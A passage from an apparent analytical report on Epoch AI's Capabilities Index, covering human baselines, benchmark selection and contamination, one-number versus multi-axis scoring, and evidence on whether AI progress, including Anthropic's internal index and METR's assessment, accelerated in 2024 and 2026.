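The human scale is based on the 14 scores in the table, and many of them are weak evidence. The skilled generalists' 40% in mathematics comes from one computer science student, and the top performer's 90% comes from one winner of three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both results cover all levels of the MATH benchmark, but the researchers entered them under Level 5, the hardest. Both people would probably have scored lower on Level 5 alone, so their groups may look more capable than they are.

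Other entries have different problems. The skilled generalists' 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it is a poor measure of how far below the benchmark's difficulty they are. The 79.6% on PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, not a test result. The 35% on FrontierMath is the share of problems that several teams, with 40 members in all, solved between them in four and a half hours with internet access.

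The researchers forecast that models will reach the top performer's level by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. They caution that the human data are sparse. At 0.55 units a year, an error of half a unit in the top performer's position would move the date by almost 11 months, more than the width of the interval.

The estimates also conflict with the time-horizon formula. If the formula applied to people, an average human at 0.55 would have a horizon of about 5 seconds, a skilled generalist 3 minutes and a domain expert 2 hours. Yet METR bases its task times on how long people take to complete the tasks, and some take many hours. Differences between the two versions of the scale are far too small to explain the conflict. A person and an AI model with the same benchmark scores can evidently differ greatly in how long they can work on a problem.

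The names of the groups can therefore mislead. One reader of the post objected that the average human is still employable. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab says reaching an expert's level on a benchmark does not mean a model can replace experts at work. Hong's test of two leading models on Epoch AI's own work supports that warning, since neither met the standard for employees although both were far above the domain experts' position.

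#### Easy for people and hard for models

The table shows this ordering only because the researchers left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks. When they included all 38, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

Average humans scored 77% on ARC-AGI's puzzles. On Epoch AI's curve, that score alone implies an ECI of 151, slightly above GPT-5. Science and engineering graduates scored 98%, which implies 164. The puzzles have a high difficulty rating because AI models found them hard, so people who solve them get a high ECI. On MMLU, average humans scored only 34.5%, not far above guessing, although many AI models find that exam easy.

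No single set of difficulties can fit both AI models' scores and the average human's, because ARC-AGI is harder than MMLU for the models but much easier for the average human. An index with one axis has to use a compromise that describes people badly, whereas a statistical model with several skill axes can give people and AI models different strengths.

The researchers removed the benchmarks on which human and AI difficulty did not match, which hides this problem without solving it. People outperform models on most of the removed benchmarks, so leaving them out makes people look weaker overall and brings forward the dates at which models overtake them. The results are easier to defend as a comparison on technical and scientific tests, which is how the researchers describe them.

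Missing data explain part of the strange ordering. Average humans have many scores on common-sense tests and almost none on hard scientific ones, while experts have the opposite. When the researchers filled some of the gaps with estimated scores, most expert groups moved back above average humans, though average humans still ranked too high. This is only weak evidence, because the estimates reflected the researchers' own expectations. Giving the same people both ARC-AGI and GPQA Diamond would show how much of the problem comes from missing data and how much from using a single axis.

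## How the choice of benchmarks changes the index

An index's builders choose its benchmarks, and a different selection could put AI models in a different order. It could also keep the order but change the distances between models, or show that a single number is not enough to describe them. Ruling out one of these problems does not rule out the others.

### How far the order changes

Researchers often compare two scales by their rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order. The rank correlations between capability indices are high, but many models can still have different ranks on different indices. For n models and a rank correlation of ρ, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a model's two ranks is √((1 − ρ)(n² − 1) / 6).

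| Scales compared | Models | Rank correlation | Typical difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Intelligence*, with and without six suspect benchmarks | 496 | 0.998 | 9 places |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* and the ECI | 118 | 0.97 | 8 places |
| *The Price of Intelligence* and the ECI | 504 | 0.930 | 54 places |

The correlations are high mainly because the models cover a wide range of capability. Almost any selection of benchmarks will rank GPT-5 above GPT-4. Models of similar capability change places much more easily, and the ten best models in the 2025 paper were within 0.2 raw units of each other. The selection of benchmarks can therefore decide which of the leading models ranks first.

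### Dropping benchmarks at random

Ho and colleagues tested how much their estimate of progress depends on individual benchmarks. In each of 100 runs, they dropped a random share of the benchmarks, refitted the index and measured how fast the best models were improving. The median rate was 0.54 raw units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Over three years, that range amounts to a gain of 1.3 to 1.9 units, or about 1.2 to 1.8 times the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

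No single benchmark seems to be responsible for the upward trend. Recalculating the index with random subsets of the benchmarks shows how much chance in their selection affects the result, but it doesn't reveal a bias in the full set, because each subset keeps roughly the same mix of subjects. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. To test the effect of that bias, they would have to remove whole subjects rather than random benchmarks.

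The small effect of changing the anchor says less about this question, because the other benchmarks all stay in the fit.

### Benchmarks that developers report

A model can score higher on a benchmark than its general ability warrants if its training data contained the questions or close copies of them. Researchers call this contamination. Developers can also train models on similar tasks without using the questions.

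Ho and colleagues looked for signs of both. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had published a result on it. Benchmarks that developers don't report tend to be newer and harder, so the researchers compared only benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine reported and ten unreported.

They estimated the models' capabilities from each group separately, repeating the calculation with different anchors. On average, the estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 raw units higher. That is about 3 ECI points, or two to three months of progress at 0.55 raw units a year.

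To test whether chance could explain the difference between the two groups of benchmarks, the benchmarks were randomly split into two groups 100 times for each anchor. The random groups differed by at least as much as the real ones in 22% of cases on average (p = 0.22), so the difference is not statistically significant.

#### What the test could miss

With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect. It also averages over all models, so if one model in ten scored 1 unit too high because its developer had trained it on the reported benchmarks, the average difference would be only 0.1 units.

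The labels are also crude. A benchmark counts as optimized-for even if only one developer reported it, and developers may train for benchmarks they never mention. Including only recent benchmarks also left out the ones whose questions have been public longest, such as MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K.

The test can't detect inflation that affects all models equally, either. Suppose contamination adds one logit to every model's score on a benchmark. The benchmark's estimated difficulty will fall, and the models' estimated capabilities will stay the same. Uniform contamination therefore does an index little harm, but contamination that helps some models more than others does distort it, for example if it helps newer models more than older ones, or open-weight models more than closed ones.

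### The same order with different distances

Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute looked for uneven effects of this kind in *The Price of Intelligence*. The study's scale relies on ten benchmarks to link older and newer models. Nine had enough data to test whether models with equal estimated capability but different release years scored differently. The test allowed for scores flattening near the ceiling.

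Six benchmarks failed: MMLU, GSM8K, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, GPQA Diamond and the ARC Challenge (a science quiz unrelated to ARC-AGI). All six date from 2023 or earlier, so the test by Ho and colleagues didn't cover them.

Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years. A more direct test compares models released before a benchmark with models released after it. This was impossible for seven of the ten benchmarks, which are older than nearly every model in the data.

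#### Why the price index moved

Zhu then refitted the scale without the six benchmarks. The models stayed in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.998, as shown in the table above), but a price index built on the scale changed a lot.

The price index measures how fast AI gets cheaper at constant quality. To calculate it, Zhu estimates how much more customers pay for a more capable model and compares each new model's price with what its capability would have cost before. An invented example with three models shows how the index can change while the models stay in the same order.

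| Model | Price | Capability with all benchmarks | Capability without the suspect benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older basic model | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| Older advanced model | $2 | 1 | 2 |
| New model | $2 | 2 | 3 |

When the index includes all the benchmarks, the price of older models doubles with one extra unit of capability. At that rate, the new model would have cost $4. It costs $2, so the price at constant quality has fallen by 50%.

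Without the suspect benchmarks, the price doubles every two units. The new model is still one unit above the older advanced model, but one unit now raises the price by only 41%, to $2.83. The fall is 29%. The rank correlation between the two scales is exactly 1, because it depends only on the order of the scores and not on the distances between them.

The same thing happened in Zhu's data. When the capability estimates were treated as exact, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all the benchmarks and by 1.55 without the six. But the extra price customers paid for one standard deviation of capability fell by about half when the six were removed, from 1.00 to 0.48 log units.

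How much this matters depends on how the price index handles uncertainty about capability. The table gives the annual fall in price from January 2025 to July 2026. Regression calibration moves uncertain capability estimates towards those of models that went on sale in the same month. The plausible-values method repeats the calculation with 20 random draws from each model's range of uncertainty.

| Method | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six | Difference in log points (95% interval) |
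|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates treated as exact | 59% | 32% | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Regression calibration | 53% | 30% | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Plausible values | 40% | 29% | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

Zhu chose plausible values before seeing the results, and this method does not establish that the price index changed. However, it is known to understate the link between capability and price, which would hide part of any change. The other two methods both show a clear change, so the evidence that the distances moved is fairly strong.

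The evidence that contamination moved them is much weaker, because removing six of the ten benchmarks that link old and new models could disturb the scale even if all six were uncontaminated. Zhu could check this by removing other sets of six and seeing whether the price index moves as much. The size of the effect also doesn't carry over directly to the ECI, which estimates all its benchmarks together instead of fixing ten of them first.

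#### An economic measure that hardly changed

Some estimates change little when the index uses different benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates how fast improvements in the best models reduce demand for an unchanged model. The result was 2.27 log points a year with the study's own capability index and 2.34 with the ECI, which uses different benchmarks.

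The results from the two indices are closer than the numbers used to calculate them. The best models improved by 1.24 standard deviations a year on the study's index and 1.16 on the ECI. One standard deviation of capability raised demand by 1.85 on the study's index and 2.05 on the ECI. The calculation multiplies growth by the effect on demand, so the two differences nearly cancel. This did not happen in Zhu's data, where the price of capability fell but the gain in capability did not rise to match.

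Some of the agreement is also luck. The effects on demand have standard errors of 0.48 and 0.40, so two equally good indices could easily have differed by much more than 3%.

### Selective reporting

Developers choose which results to publish with a new model. Suppose a model's scores scatter by ten percentage points around what its capability predicts, and its developer runs ten benchmarks but publishes only the four highest scores. On average, those scores will be about 9 points too high. If the benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 per ECI point and the model should score about 50% on each, this selection raises its ECI by 3.6 points.

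Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards are a safeguard because, as Epoch AI points out, their results are reported whatever the outcome. Four such scores would halve the error in the example to 1.8 points.

The safeguard works less well for older benchmarks. Zhu classified the sources of 4,605 scores from Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI produced 23% of them, independent leaderboards 34% and developers 26%, and the rest had no clear source. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten linking benchmarks but only 19% on the others. Selective reporting could therefore distort the index most where it connects old models to new ones.

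#### Taking the best result

The ECI also selects among results by using only each model's best one. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, the best result is taken across the companies that host the model and across effort settings. This avoids penalising a model because someone tested it badly, but it gives models with more test runs more chances of getting a high score by luck.

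Suppose a model has five runs that differ only by luck, which typically moves a score by three percentage points. The best score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. At a slope of 0.1 and an expected score near 50%, that corresponds to 1.4 ECI points. A model with only one run gets no such boost. Leading models probably benefit most, because more people test them.

#### Scores that move without new data

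Refitting the index can also spread errors from some models' results to other models' scores. Suppose a model from 2024 has four benchmark scores that count equally. Newer models then do worse than expected on one of those benchmarks, so the next fit raises its difficulty by 2 points. The 2024 model's score on that benchmark now implies a capability 2 points higher, and its ECI rises by about half a point even though nobody has retested it.

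Adding newer models' results can change an old model's score, because the index re-estimates how difficult the benchmark is. The new estimate is usually better, since the added results provide better information about the benchmark. But if the newer models did unusually well because they had trained on the questions, the benchmark would look too easy and the old model would lose points. A small change in an old score is therefore not evidence of an error in that model's own results.

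### Whether one number is enough

If models differed only in general capability, one number per model would predict all its scores, apart from noise. Burnham (2025) tested this in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* using principal components analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains.

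The leading component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. An index like the ECI relies on this pattern.

The 2025 paper's equation explained 86% of the variation, but that figure includes the differences in difficulty between benchmarks, whereas principal components analysis removes each benchmark's average before comparing models. Even half may be too high, because Burnham filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably made the general pattern look stronger.

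#### A component that looks like Claude

The next component was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. Burnham named it "Claudiness" after a colleague recognised Anthropic's Claude models in its weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer's graphical interface | 0.37 |
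| OSWorld | Using ordinary computer programs | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest FrontierMath problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model ranks high on this component if it does better at long practical tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from its general capability. Ho and colleagues describe this strength as coding, although most of the largest positive weights are on computer-use benchmarks. The five highest-ranked models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

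The component is statistically weak, but it agrees with the 2025 paper's prediction errors for Claude models on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench. The two analyses use much the same data, so they are not fully independent.

#### Opposite models at the two fixed points

Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most Claude-like models, and GPT-5 was among the least. Epoch AI sets the ECI's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the size of one ECI point depends on the gap between two models with opposite strengths.

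The unit therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks. Adding more mathematics benchmarks would probably widen the gap between the two anchor models, but Epoch AI would rescale that gap to 20 points. If the gap widened by 10% and a model at 174 stayed the same distance above GPT-5 before rescaling, its score would drop to about 172. The unit would be more stable if the two anchors had similar strengths.

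#### Why studies find different numbers of skills

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about how many abilities lie behind benchmark scores. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions two examples from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić found a single general factor.

The blog attributes such conflicts partly to benchmark collections that cover too few kinds of ability. A statistical method can separate two skills only if some benchmarks depend more on one skill and some depend more on the other, and if the models differ in which skill they are better at. The number of skills a study finds therefore depends partly on its choice of benchmarks and models.

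### Scores for separate domains

Epoch AI deals with specialization through domain scores. Its mathematics and software scores use the difficulties and slopes from the general index. They can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level but, as Epoch AI warns, they can't show that AI is improving faster at mathematics than at other things. Suppose each new generation doubles its odds of success on most benchmarks and quadruples them on mathematics benchmarks. The general fit will give the mathematics benchmarks slopes about twice as steep. Dividing the larger gain in logits by the steeper slope gives the same number of points, so mathematics scores rise no faster than general ones.

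The fixed points could also distort the domain scores. Epoch AI says it rescales the results to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 after refitting. If it does so separately in each domain, GPT-5's particular strength in mathematics can't appear in its mathematics score, and later models' scores are lower than they otherwise would be.

#### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity needs a different method because the general index has almost no benchmarks for it. Epoch AI adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and refits the whole scale before calculating the domain scores. Some models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, then get a cybersecurity score but no general one.

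The general ECI can therefore predict hacking ability only indirectly, to the extent that models good at mathematics, coding and science also tend to be good at hacking. The domain score is the better guide for decisions about cybersecurity risk.

### Indices with several axes

Domain scores require people to sort benchmarks by subject. Multidimensional IRT instead infers abilities from the benchmark results. Each model has several abilities, and each benchmark has a weight for each ability. The expected score depends on the weighted sum of the abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

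#### Four axes

The four-axis version of the ECI, whose Legacy QA axis consists mostly of old question-and-answer tests, works this way. The benchmarks with the purest weights on the other axes show what each one measures:

- **Fluid intelligence:** ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, which are mostly visual puzzles.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** GPQA's science questions, FrontierMath and tests of knowledge about chemistry and biology.
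- **Agentic capabilities:** SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, in which models carry out long tasks.

The four-axis version predicted left-out scores far better than the one-axis version, by about 1,000 (give or take 33) on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. But the data included human test-takers, who find some puzzles easy that AI models find hard. Some of the improvement probably comes from describing people better, so it may overstate how much AI models differ from each other.

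The data were also too sparse to determine the axes. Only 6% of the table had scores, with about six for the average test-taker, and repeated runs of the fit found different axes. All ten runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers assumed that expert groups are at least as good as less expert ones at everything, and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last. Even then, four runs placed 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis.

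Nobody has tested a leading model on the eight benchmarks that most clearly define the Legacy QA axis, so the leading models' positions on that axis come mainly from assumptions. Adding axes therefore replaces one rough number with several, some with very little evidence behind them.

#### Different skills within one benchmark

Results on single questions provide much more information. *BenchMIRT*, released by the research institute Ai2 in September 2026, uses the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The method had no labels separating the two kinds of benchmark, but it found the same two main abilities, general reasoning and safety, each time the researchers ran the analysis.

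Some benchmarks did not measure what their labels suggest. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, but models' scores on it tracked their performance on reasoning more closely than their performance on safety. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model can get it wrong because of prejudice about age or because it loses track of who did what.

Other benchmarks mix different kinds of questions. WildJailbreak has harmful requests, which models should refuse, and harmless ones, which they should answer. Results on the harmful requests correlated with safety, while results on the harmless ones correlated with general reasoning. An index that uses only the average over the whole benchmark hides this difference.

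The same answers to a benchmark could raise or lower a model's score on a capability index, depending on the scoring rule. WMDP, for example, tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The four-axis version of the ECI counts a correct answer as success, so more capable models score higher. Ai2 counts refusing or failing to answer as success, and found that models with stronger reasoning scored lower.

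BenchMIRT's choice of benchmarks also influenced its result. Ten of its 16 benchmarks were about safety, so a safety axis was likely to appear. The ECI's main benchmark collection would be unlikely to produce one, however carefully Epoch AI analysed it.

### When a single number misleads

The choice of benchmarks can decide which of two models ranks higher when each is stronger in a different area. Suppose model X scores 170 in mathematics and 160 in software, while model Y scores 162 and 166. If the index behaves roughly like a weighted average of the two, X leads only when mathematics has more than 43% of the weight.

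Epoch AI doesn't directly set how much each kind of benchmark counts toward the index. That weight depends on how many benchmarks of each kind exist, how steep and noisy they are, and whether someone has split a subject across several benchmarks. It can affect how two models compare when their order differs by subject. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for example, rank in one order overall and in the opposite order in software.

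If one model is ahead of another in every domain, no weighting can put it behind. A model is usually ahead in every domain of one a full generation older, so their order hardly depends on the choice of benchmarks. For models only a few points apart, the domain scores are more useful than the general score.

#### Work that no benchmark covers

People also use an index to judge how well a model will do at work that nobody has tested it on. Whether this is reasonable depends on why benchmark scores rise together. In what Burnham calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In what Burnham calls a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but improve together because customers want all of them and developers work on each.

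Both a deep world and a contingent world would produce a large general component in the benchmark data, so the index looks the same in either. In a deep world, a model at 170 should be better than a model at 150 at almost any new task, but in a contingent world it may be no better at a task that developers have ignored.

Burnham considers the Claudiness component a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become equally strong at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, though they might spend this money even if skills transferred well between tasks.

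A better test would be a benchmark of an unusual skill that developers have not trained for. If the general index predicted its scores well, that would support the deep view. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly get the most attention, so a test based on well-known benchmarks could make the index look like a worse predictor than it is.

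## Reading the slope as a pace of progress

A common measure of how fast AI is improving is the slope, in points per year, of a line drawn through an index's best scores over time. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found a slope of 14 ECI points a year for the best reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Earlier models had improved by 6 points a year.

### What a ratio of slopes assumes

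A slope of 14 points a year is meaningful only relative to the size of a point, which is arbitrary. In the September data, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130, so one raw unit equals about 24 ECI points, and 14 points is 0.59 raw units. The scale's zero is also arbitrary, so expressing the slope as a percentage doesn't help.

Dividing one slope by another cancels the unit. Epoch AI's trend lines rise by 14.2 and 6.4 points a year before rounding, a ratio of 2.2 whether the slopes are measured in points or raw units.

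The ratio is still meaningful only if each point represents the same amount of real improvement everywhere on the scale. If each point above 130 represented half as much improvement as each point below it, steady progress would appear to double in pace once the best models passed 130.

The ratio between two slopes also changes when progress is measured in hours of work instead of points. If a gain of 5 points corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.4 each year at 6.4 points a year and by a factor of 7 at 14.2 points a year.

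### The acceleration of 2024

Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. It dated the change to April 2024 and put the acceleration at 90%. METR's time horizon showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

Ho and colleagues found the same break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 raw units a year, or from about 8 ECI points a year to 16.

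The earlier pace is less certain than the later one. In the data behind Epoch AI's first finding, GPT-3.5 (March 2022) scores 118.6, with an interval from 104.3 to 122.2. A 10-point error in the starting score changes the average pace over a two-year period by 5 points a year.

The break came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, although reasoning models are the usual explanation for it. In Epoch AI's September data, models without reasoning also improved faster. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the next twelve months, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The small gain after GPT-4 may be partly measurement error, since the interval around GPT-4's score is 9 points wide.

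### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration also appeared in other measures.

| Measure | What it is based on | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Average scores on many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's time horizon, as a logarithm | Tasks with known human times | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Answers to single questions from several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
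| WeirdML V2 index | Results on the tasks of one machine-learning benchmark | No |

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This is stricter than choosing the curve closest to all the points, because a flexible curve can follow noise in the data it was fitted to.

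On the three measures that accelerated, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. In the September data, it started 4.7 points above the other line, or about nine months of progress at the old pace.

Several curves that bend upwards continuously did nearly as well. The test is therefore good evidence that the pace rose, but it can't show whether the pace will stay constant or keep rising.

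The three measures are also less independent than they look. The mathematics index shares FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MATH Level 5 with the ECI, and all three measures favour the checkable tasks that developers target with reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct results.

WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code, without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on these conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could have missed a real change.

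### How often the method gives a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data, where they knew whether an acceleration had happened. In a typical simulation, they created 600 models spread over ten years and 30 benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Capabilities began to rise faster at the start of 2027.

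The researchers fitted the index to the simulated scores, then fitted two joined lines to the best models' estimated capabilities, using a computer to choose where the lines met. They counted it as an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the standard level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

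In simulations with a constant pace, the method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. These false alarms are common partly because the method can place the break wherever noise makes the later points look steep.

The next table shows how much an alarm should change someone's mind, assuming that the method always detects a real acceleration.

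| False-positive rate | Probability after an alarm, if it was 20% before | Probability after an alarm, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 64% | 88% |
| 38% | 40% | 72% |
| 54% | 32% | 65% |

At the average rate, someone who thought an acceleration unlikely should still think so after the alarm. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations and other evidence to confirm them.

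The acceleration of 2024 didn't set off the alarm, because its ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the threshold of 2. A lower threshold would have caught it but would also have given more false alarms. The main evidence for a real change is therefore that the faster pace lasted from 2024 until at least the middle of 2026, by which time a chance run of good results would probably have faded.

The simulations also assume that the index's equation is correct and that one number describes each model. They therefore show how often noise produces a false acceleration, but not whether a distorted scale could produce one.

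### Whether release dates or benchmarks caused it

#### Release dates

Companies release models some time after finishing them. If a company cuts the delay from nine months to three over the course of a year, the public sees eighteen months of progress in twelve. The pace appears to rise by half, then returns to normal once the delay stops shrinking.

Shorter delays could explain a brief acceleration but not the one in Epoch AI's data. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the best reasoning models gained about 25 points. At the old pace of 6.4 points a year, the gain would have been 11. The extra 14 points equal more than two years of progress at that pace, so companies would have had to shorten their delays by more than two years to produce them.

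A burst of releases can also distort a trend line by giving one period more data points than another. Epoch AI reached the same conclusions when it repeated its analysis with only the main numbered releases from three companies, and with daily values instead of separate releases.

#### Benchmarks

Lewis's suggestion that newer benchmarks favour reasoning models, and so exaggerate the acceleration of 2024, is harder to rule out.

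Measures with a fixed set of tasks avoid part of this problem but give conflicting results. METR's time horizon accelerated, while the WeirdML V2 index did not.

Comparing developers gives another test. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page on the forum LessWrong, the commenter nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the acceleration of 2024 was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025. A rough calculation from Epoch AI's September data, using the first and last model in each period, supports this.

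| Developer | First model | Last model | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023), 126.2 | GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024), 136.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026), 161.7 | 15.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023), 119.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), 146.9 | 12.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), 146.9 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), 162.5 | 22.4 |

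If a point above 130 simply represented less progress than a point below it, both companies' scores should have risen faster once they passed 130. Anthropic's models gained 11 points a year before passing it in June 2024 and 13 points a year over the following fifteen months, an increase far short of a doubling. This is good evidence that a stretched scale is not the whole explanation.

It doesn't rule out a bias towards reasoning models in particular. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and Anthropic followed in February 2025. If new benchmarks favour reasoning models, each company's line would steepen when it began training heavily for reasoning, whatever its score at the time.

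Refitting the index without mathematics and coding benchmarks would help separate the two explanations. The acceleration should remain if it is general, but shrink or disappear if it comes from the choice of benchmarks. Testers could also write a new benchmark in a neglected subject and give it to every model released since 2023 that can still be run. It would need both easy and hard tasks so that old and new models all got middling scores.

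### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic uses a slope to judge whether AI is speeding up its own research. It introduced the AECI, its version of the ECI, in the spring 2026 safety document for Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, but most of its benchmarks are internal, so AECI and ECI scores are not comparable.

Anthropic fitted two lines to its own best models' scores over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3.

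The range is so wide because the later line is based on very few models. With so little data, a one-off jump looks the same as a faster pace. For example, if a company gains 14 points a year and a single discovery adds another 6, its yearly pace would appear to have increased even if it hadn't.

| Time since the last model before the jump | Total gain | Apparent pace per year | Ratio to the old pace |
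|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.5 points | 38 points | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 13 points | 26 points | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 20 points | 20 points | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 34 points | 17 points | 1.2 |

As new models arrive, the ratio falls towards 1 if the jump was all that happened, but stays near 2 if the pace has doubled.

Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the model represented about six months of progress in only two months on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates put it on trend on the public ECI. Those estimates are weak evidence, because Epoch AI had not yet published an official score.

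#### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic wanted to know whether AI was doubling the pace of its progress, a level its safety policy treats as a threshold. It accepted that the slope had risen but concluded that AI had not caused a doubling, for four reasons:

- Staff attributed the gains they could identify to human research, done without much help from the weaker models available at the time.
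- The slope reflects the help of earlier models, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up the work on its successors.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but experiments also need computing power. Anthropic calculated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.
- Early claims that the model had made major discoveries on its own turned out to be exaggerated.

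The first reason is the most direct, but Anthropic did not publish the details, which it described as research-sensitive. The third depends on a survey, and people often misjudge their own productivity. None of the four reasons comes from the index, which measures how fast scores rise, not what causes the rise.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace

METR later examined the same question with access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at the company. The main measurement uses the AECI rather than METR's own MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues published two weeks after the assessment.

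According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

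"Twice as fast" compares the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives the baseline as the pace a year earlier, which is close but not the same. Both comparisons use points on Anthropic's scale, so they assume that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on that scale.

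#### Why the ratio is lower for all developers

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

Epoch AI's public data give almost the same two ratios. Anthropic's pace in the table above rose from 12.4 to 22.4 points a year, a ratio of 1.8. The best score from any developer rose by 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025 and by 18.2 from then until June 2026, a ratio of 1.4.

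These data suggest a third reason, that Anthropic was catching up. Its best model was 3.4 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, but Anthropic held the record by June 2026, so its best score had to rise faster than the record did over that period.

The ratio of 1.4 is fragile because the earlier period ends and the later one begins with GPT-5 Pro, whose score of 150.3 was about 2 points below the trend. If its true capability were on the trend line, at 152.4, the two paces would be nearly equal. That value is within its 90% interval, which extends up to 152.5, so the public data can't establish that the overall record sped up again in late 2025.

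#### A jump, a faster pace or both

The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different trend lines. The recent trend was 29 AECI points a year, and METR had argued that a one-off jump did not fully explain it. But dprkay found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fitted well.

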